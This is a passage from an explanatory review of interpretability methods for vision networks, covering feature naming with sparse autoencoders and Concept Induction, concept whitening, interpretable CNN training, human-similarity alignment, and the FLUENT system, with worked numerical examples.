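Single features in a large dictionary can be hard to name because each represents only a detail. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents on image patches from a version of CLIP. They used a "Matryoshka" design, in which the latents form nested groups and each group must reconstruct the activations on its own. The latents in the smallest group therefore tend to represent general concepts, and those added in larger groups tend to represent what the smaller groups miss.

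The usual way to name such a latent is to find the phrase whose CLIP vector is closest to the latent's direction. This works for early latents but often fails for later ones. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore look for each latent's parents first. A latent is a parent of another, its child, if it is active on nearly all the patches where the child is active, with strongly activated patches counting for more. They add the directions of all the parents and a constant vector to the child's direction, then search for a phrase.

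Suppose the parent "airplane" has the direction (1, 0) and its child (0, 0.7), and the constant is zero. The list contains "airplane" at (1, 0), "wing" at (0.8, 0.6) and "feather" at (0, 1). The child alone is closest to "feather", with a cosine similarity of 1, against 0.6 for "wing". Adding the parent gives (1, 0.7), which has a similarity of more than 0.99 with "wing" and 0.57 with "feather".

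The evidence that the resulting names are accurate is limited. In one study, people wrote their own short names for the latents, and these were closer in meaning to CFM's names than to names drawn at random from the same set, but random names are a weak baseline. In another test, the researchers gave the language model gpt-5-mini photographs and the names of the ten strongest concepts that each method reported, and asked whether each concept was present. CFM did better than the earlier methods, but a feature that responds only to wings would pass this test even if it were named "airplane". Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that the naming could still be improved.

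The evidence that the latents themselves are coherent is better. In a study of about 1,000 latents, participants rated more than half as mostly or completely consistent. They also rated most of the parent–child pairs they were shown as mostly or fully related. For such pairs, a judge model's choice of parent matched CFM's in about 80 percent of cases.

### Concept Induction: what "confirmed" means

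Concept Induction uses logic to choose names from a hierarchy of concepts. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) applied it to 64 units near the end of a scene classifier, using photographs from ten categories of the SUN2012 collection. For each unit, they compared photographs that produced at least 80 percent of its highest activation with photographs that produced at most 20 percent. Annotators had already listed the objects in each photograph, and a program linked these objects to a concept hierarchy from Wikipedia. The program then searched for the expression that best separated the two groups, such as "snowy mountain" or "pillow and ceiling fan".

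To test a name, the researchers downloaded up to 100 pictures from Google Images. They counted the name as confirmed if at least 80 percent of the pictures in the main test set activated the unit. They confirmed names for 32 of the 64 units, compared with 19 in the earlier study on ADE20K. The two studies also used different networks, so the increase can't be attributed to the photographs alone.

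A unit can meet this requirement without being selective. In a second set of pictures, all of those for "fence" activated the "fence" unit, but so did 79 percent of the pictures for other names. The "crosswalk" unit was much more specific, as it was activated by 95 percent of the pictures for "crosswalk" and 23 percent of the others. The confirmation rule is a form of precision, so it also doesn't measure what else activates a unit. A statistical test on the second set partly corrects for this by requiring stronger activations on pictures of the named concept than on other pictures. Of the 32 units, 29 passed the test, and one unit each for "cars", "plant" and "field" failed.

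### Where blurred boundaries return

None of these methods needs an annotator to outline a wing, but the vocabulary still partly determines the boundary. If CLIP-Dissect's list has no phrase for the wing root, a feature for that area has to get a neighbouring name, as in *Network Dissection*. A language model can generate a new phrase, but LINE can test it only if the image generator can draw it. Zaigrajew and colleagues give "weighted axis" as an example of a phrase the generator could not draw.

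Tests on generated images tend to miss differences in how features respond to borderline cases. *CoSy* describes its generated images as prototypical, so a prompt for "airplane wing" will mostly produce clear cases. If one feature responds only to ordinary wings and another also responds to blended wing bodies, both could score equally well because the images are unlikely to include such borderline aircraft. *CoSy* and LINE also reduce each picture's activation map to a single number, so their scores can't show whether a feature's activation stops at the fuselage or extends into it.

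Whoever judges the images also sets a boundary for the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues describe tests with human raters in which they round the share of "yes" answers to 0 or 1. Suppose that in the example with three names, ten of the photographs that activate the feature show blended wing bodies, which the table didn't count as wings. If 40 percent of raters see a wing in each of these photographs, the labels round to 0 and the IoU of "wing" stays at 0.57. If 60 percent do, the labels round to 1 and the IoU rises to 0.64.

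Correlation can use the shares without rounding, which helps when a concept has no sharp edge. In the 2026 studies, though, the graded scores came from SigLIP, and a similarity of 0.6 between a picture and the word "wing" doesn't mean that 60 percent of people would say the picture shows a wing. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captioned images, so SigLIP scores may also support a CLIP-based name because the concept's boundary falls in the same place in both models. Only ratings from people could show whether they draw the boundary there too.

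### How people judge an imprecise match

Even a well-tested explanation can mislead people who misinterpret its examples. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, studied this with 33 people and a simulated AI that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. For each of 60 scenes, participants saw the decision and five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised. They rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. Müller chose all the snippets by hand to control how they differed from the scene. The table's example is a scene with a person walking on the tracks.

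| Type of explanation | What the five snippets showed | Average rating, all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside or away from tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People with similar clothes | 31.9 |

Participants rated generalisations lower than precise matches, and no differently from snippets that all showed the same wrong action. Müller had expected generalisations to do as well as precise matches, because a person on the tracks is in danger whether walking or standing. Participants did notice when the position relative to the tracks was wrong, and position matters most for danger.

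Participants also wrote a short label for each set of snippets. For generalisations, 94 percent of the labels mentioned the relation to the tracks and 37 percent mentioned an action. The figures for wrong actions were almost the same. Many people could therefore name the common element without giving the AI credit for it. The ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the decision. Precise explanations averaged 90.8 when participants agreed that a scene was dangerous and 40.7 when they disagreed.

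The study is small, and its ratings measure approval of the AI, not understanding of a feature. If the result carries over, people may find an explanation of an airliner less convincing when it shows the wings of gliders, biplanes and airliners than when it shows five airliner wings. Yet a general "wing" feature should produce the varied set, while the five airliner wings could come from a feature that responds to nothing else.

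## Changing the network or the vocabulary so that they fit

Most methods for matching concepts to features take the trained network and the list of words as given. If the best match for "wing" is poor, the network may have no feature close to that concept, in which case a better search won't help. Researchers can then change the network by training it so that some feature corresponds to "wing", or change the vocabulary by finding other words for what the network computes.

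### Whether there is a good match to find

Transfer learning, in which engineers reuse the layers of a trained network for a new task, is one reason to expect good matches. As Freiesleben points out, it works well even with little new training data, so the features can't all be quirks of the original photographs. Some also look like human concepts. For example, Bau and colleagues found that a network trained only to classify scenes had a unit that detected airplanes. But transfer learning shows only that features are useful in general, and people may not have a word for a useful feature.

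Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network gets them wrong, suggest that many features are not human concepts. In one well-known case, a network mistook a panda for a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for people to notice. A network that used only human concepts shouldn't make this mistake. Freiesleben reports that Ilyas and colleagues (2019) concluded that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. For instance, a texture typical of sweaters can reliably identify sweaters in new photographs, although people don't rely on it. Freiesleben speculates that there are many more useful non-human concepts than human ones.

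However, an adversarial example doesn't prove that a particular human concept is missing. If faint noise makes a network label an airliner a "bus", the network must be using something besides the wing, but it could still have a good wing feature and give it too little weight. Freiesleben similarly says that the panda's shape should have outweighed any gibbon-like texture.

In Freiesleben's summary, the philosopher Florian Boge (2023) argues instead that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which stand in for a concept in certain contexts but don't capture its meaning or its relations to other concepts. A proxy for "wing" might distinguish a Boeing 747 from a Dash 8 as well as the real concept would, yet fail on a glider. Sharma's feature 3892, whose strongest patches all came from 747s, could be such a proxy, but those patches alone aren't enough to show that it is.

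If a network spreads a concept over many units, rotating the activations may be enough to give the concept its own axis. If the network has only a proxy for the concept, it needs different training. If it relies on a pattern that has no name, people need a new word for it.

### Training each filter to respond to one part

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, changed the training of convolutional networks so that each filter in the top layers responds to one part of one kind of object. (A filter is the set of weights that produces one channel.) Their method needs no labels for parts. It compares each filter's activation map with a set of templates, one for every position where the part might be. On a map with n squares to a side, a template has the values

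t = τ × max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the template's centre, and τ is a small positive constant. The method assigns each filter to the category that activates it most. Training pushes the filter's map towards the template centred on its strongest activation on pictures of that category, and towards a template that is negative everywhere on other pictures, so that the filter stays inactive there.

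On an 8 by 8 map, the template's value is τ at the centre, half of that one step away, zero at two steps and −τ from four steps onwards. Only 5 of the 64 squares are positive. This suits a compact part such as an animal's head, but a wing that stretches across half the photograph is too large for it, so the filter would probably learn to detect something smaller, such as an engine or a wing tip. The method also treats a shape repeated across an object as a texture. Zhang and colleagues expect an animal's left and right eyes to get separate filters, and an airliner's two wings could too. But a filter assigned to airplanes shouldn't respond to birds' wings, which would remove one ambiguity of the word "wing".

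Zhang and colleagues tested the method on animals. They counted a filter as matching a part in a picture if the IoU was above 0.2, a much stricter cut-off than *Network Dissection*'s 0.04. A filter's score was the share of pictures in which it matched its best part. The table shows average scores for networks that had to distinguish one of six animals in Pascal-Part from everything else.

| Network | Part score, ordinary | Part score, modified | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, modified |
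|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.35 | 0.65 | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| VGG-M | 0.36 | 0.71 | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| VGG-S | 0.26 | 0.39 | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 98.7% | 95.4% |

Making the filters clearer lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. But when the networks had to tell all six animals apart, the modified versions were more accurate. VGG-16, for example, improved from 89.7 to 91.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filters with a clear meaning early in training make the rest of the learning easier. By contrast, Freiesleben describes an experiment by Leavitt and Morcos in which pushing units to respond to single classes reduced performance. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues pushed units to respond to parts rather than whole classes.

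The tests provide little evidence about wings because the researchers merged a bird's wings, neck and torso into one part, so a filter for wings and a filter for the breast would have received the same label. They found that the filters usually responded to heads. The training selects the parts, so a researcher who needs a wing feature can't request one, and someone still has to name the filters afterwards.

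### Tying an axis to a concept

With concept whitening, the researcher chooses the concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced the batch normalisation step in one layer of a network with

output = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

where z is the layer's activation vector and μ is its average. The matrix W "whitens" the activations, which means that it gives every axis the same variance and removes the correlations between axes. Q then rotates the result. Any rotation leaves the activations whitened, so the researchers can pick the one that places each concept's example pictures as high as possible on an axis of their own. *Network Dissection* used a random rotation to destroy the matches between units and concepts, and concept whitening uses a carefully chosen one to create them.

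Training alternates between the network's normal task and the concepts, adjusting Q after every 20 batches of ordinary pictures. The example pictures for the concepts can come from a separate collection, so the main training set needs no concept labels. Chen and colleagues used objects cut out of MS COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 labelled kinds of object.

The researchers examined the "airplane" axis in an 18-layer network that classified scenes. When they whitened layer 2, the top-ranked pictures on this axis generally showed a white or grey object against a blue background. When they whitened layer 16, the top pictures showed airplanes. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on the "airplane" axis than on the "bed" axis in early layers, but this order reversed in later ones. A sunset ranked low on the "airplane" axis in early layers because of its warm colours and rose in later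 layers, perhaps because the network used the sky to detect airplanes. The axis was labelled "airplane" in every layer because the researchers wanted it to represent that concept, but they had to look at the pictures to find out what it responded to.

In four networks, replacing one layer and training for one more pass through the data changed accuracy only slightly, by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. These tests used only three concepts at a time, though the researchers report similar results with other numbers of concepts.

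Whitening also separated the concepts. In an ordinary network, pictures of different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.74 in layer 16, compared with 0.05 after whitening. When Chen and colleagues trained a network to classify the concepts along its axes without whitening, the similarity stayed at around 0.74, so concept labels alone were not enough to make the directions distinct.

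To test whether the network used an axis, they shuffled its values among the test pictures and measured how much the errors increased. Shuffling the "airplane" axis clearly increased errors on airfields but barely changed them on bedrooms. This test comes closer than any overlap score to Freiesleben's requirement of a functional role, although an axis that also responded to open sky might pass.

The axes have to be perpendicular, so they fit poorly when concepts occur together. Suppose that after whitening, pictures of wings average (1, 0) and pictures of engines average (0.8, 0.6). These averages are only 37 degrees apart. The best rotation puts the wing axis at (0.89, −0.45) and the engine axis at (0.45, 0.89).

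| | Score on the wing axis | Score on the engine axis |
|---|---|---|
| Average wing picture | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Average engine picture | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Each axis is 27 degrees away from its own concept's direction, so a picture of a wing scores about half as high on the engine axis as on the wing axis. Training the earlier layers might separate the two concepts, but not if every example of a wing also shows an engine. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, using "airplane" and "sky" as their example, and suggest allowing correlated axes within groups of related concepts.

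### Reorganising a network by human similarity judgements

Researchers can also try to make the whole layer more human-like without assigning any axis a meaning. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind did this with odd-one-out judgements, in which people see three pictures and choose the one that doesn't belong. Given a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people choose the starfish, but most vision models chose the cat because they relied on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

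The judgements came from THINGS, a dataset with millions of human choices but only a few thousand images. Large models trained directly on so few images soon overfit and lose much of their earlier ability. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

1. They froze a large pretrained model, a version of SigLIP, and trained a small adapter on top of it to reproduce the human choices.
2. They used this "teacher" to make millions of new odd-one-out choices about a million different images. They call the resulting dataset AligNet.
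3. They trained other models, the "students", on these choices.

In the students, pictures of two dogs moved closer together, while pictures of an owl and a truck moved further apart. Lampinen and Greff report that the students agreed with people substantially more often on every similarity task they tried. The students were also better at learning a category from a single image and at handling unfamiliar kinds of pictures. However, the method required millions of human judgements, and because the students learned from the teacher's imitation of people, they may have picked up the teacher's mistakes.

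A student model's uncertainty about a choice correlated strongly with how long people took to make it. The students may have learned which comparisons people find hard, but a slow answer doesn't show whether the picture was unclear or the concept had a blurred boundary.

A method that needs far fewer resources had a similar effect. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into a few very broad categories instead of the usual 1,000 classes. To create the categories, they found the principal components of an existing network's activations, which are the directions along which the photographs' activations varied most. They split the photographs at the median of each component, so three components gave 2³ = 8 categories.

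Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with an analysis of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 kinds of object. The network trained on eight categories agreed with people better than the same network trained on 1,000 classes, and better than every pretrained model they tested, including versions of CLIP and DINO. Networks trained on coarse categories with 10,000 photographs, about 1 percent of the total, also did better than the 1,000-class network trained on all of them. The categories have to be meaningful, though. When they split the photographs by raw pixel values instead, the networks matched brain recordings poorly.

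Mehta and Bonner also wrote eight categories by hand, combining three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. These categories also produced better agreement with human similarity judgements than the 1,000 classes did. Unlike the DeepMind method, neither version used similarity judgements in training.

The measure may favour broad categories. It ranks all pairs of objects by similarity, and most pairs, such as a gorilla and an engine, come from different broad groups. A network can therefore score well by separating animals from vehicles, even if it is poor at comparing one aircraft with another. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that recognising finer categories requires further learning.

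### Why human-like geometry doesn't supply a wing feature

Both studies measure how pictures are arranged relative to one another. In the earlier example with one unit for wings and one for trees, rotating the layer by 45 degrees left neither unit responding to wings alone. But a rotation doesn't change the distances between pictures, so a comparison based on distance can't detect it.

Mehta and Bonner compared similarities because the units of a network don't correspond one to one with the measurements from people. Their measure uses correlations instead of plain distances, so a rotation could change it slightly, but it doesn't show what any unit or direction means either.

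A linear classifier could still find the wing direction in the rotated layer. A more serious problem is that the judgements concern whole objects. Someone who says that an airliner is more like a helicopter than a duck hasn't said where the wing is or whether it affected the choice. With the handwritten categories, an airliner and a lighthouse share the label "artificial, large, outdoor", so the training never requires the network to separate a wing from a fuselage. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that similar representations don't guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human-like way. A human-like arrangement might make a wing feature easier to find, but researchers would have to test this with labelled wings.

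### New words for machine concepts

If a network relies on a pattern that people don't recognise, an existing word will misdescribe it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue this in their 2025 paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. In an earlier talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, compared the problem to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, which means an affection between liking and love that grows only with time. A foreigner has to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it.

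The best evidence in the talk that people can learn machine concepts comes from chess. Kim and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its network that were stronger along the moves it chose than along those it rejected. To check that a direction could be taught, they trained another program on positions where that direction was strong, then tested it on new ones. This test removed 96 percent of the candidates. They also kept only directions that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

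Grandmasters then chose moves in a set of positions, saw what AlphaZero would have played, and chose moves in new positions that involved the same concept. According to Kim, all of them improved, some significantly, but none of them learned certain concepts. In one example, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two less valuable pieces to gain a long-term advantage. Learning took considerable effort even though the students were among the best players in the world. Kim, who is not an expert player, spent hours or even days trying to understand a single concept.

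The grandmasters learned from examples rather than words, so the study doesn't show that a new word would have been enough. A word taught only by examples can also be misunderstood. Rane and colleagues recount the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing again wouldn't show which is meant. If researchers coined a word for a feature that is active where the wing meets the fuselage, people who saw only the image patches that activate it most might take the word to mean the fairing, the whole wing or any smooth grey surface.

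A vision study could follow the chess procedure by asking people to predict the feature's activation on new pictures before and after they see examples. The pictures should include near misses, such as a wing without its root. Such a study is easier in chess, because the quality of a move doesn't depend on what people call it.

### Explanations in an expert's own terms

Researchers can translate a network's output into terms that experts already use, instead of teaching people new concepts. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called FLUENT. Experts write a list of visual concepts and rules that combine them. For example, a "green metallic sweat bee" has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. The researchers train a separate linear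 classifier for each concept on the features of a pretrained network and measure how often each classifier is wrong.

For a new picture, FLUENT scores every rule by how well it explains both the predicted class and the predicted concepts:

score = P(predicted class | rule's class) × Σ Π P(predicted concept | true concept) P(true concept)

The product is over the concepts the rule mentions, and the sum is over every combination of them that satisfies the rule. Suppose there are only two rules: an airliner has an engine, and a glider doesn't. The network classifies a picture as a glider, but the engine classifier detects an engine. The network classifies 90 percent of gliders and 20 percent of airliners as gliders. The engine classifier detects an engine in 95 percent of pictures that show one and 10 percent of those that don't, and half of all pictures show an engine.

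| Rule | Calculation | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner: engine | 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.5 | 0.095 | 68% |
| Glider: no engine | 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.5 | 0.045 | 32% |

FLUENT would select the airliner rule but still report the network's answer, "glider", so the rule can't be the reason for that answer. Mirhaji and colleagues state that a selected rule is an interpretation of the evidence in the expert's terms, not a reconstruction of the network's reasoning.

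The first test used artificial data with 3 classes, 16 concepts and 6 rules. In the main configuration, each concept needed 500 positive and 500 negative examples, or 16,000 labels in total. The best of 12 networks led to the right rule for 96.7 percent of the pictures. Two versions of another network, ConvNeXt V2, classified more than 94 percent of the pictures correctly, but the concept classifiers were right 93.3 percent of the time on one version and 56.9 percent on the other. The second version led to the right rule in 54.0 percent of cases. A network can therefore be good at a task even when a linear classifier can hardly find the expert's concepts in it.

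In a test using four concepts and photographs of three groups of bees, the class implied by the selected rule was less accurate than the network's own answer for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers used the same photographs to estimate the error rates. They also assigned the concepts to whole classes instead of checking each photograph, so a bee could count as having pollen on its legs when none was visible. They have not yet tested whether the explanations help users.

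FLUENT illustrates a concept by covering one square of the picture at a time and highlighting the square whose loss lowers the concept's score most. For "wing", this could direct a user to the right area, but the square's edges follow a grid, not the wing's outline. The method also assumes that every picture satisfies exactly one rule. If an expert's rules for aircraft required either "separate wings" or "no separate wings", someone would have to decide in advance which applies to a blended wing body.
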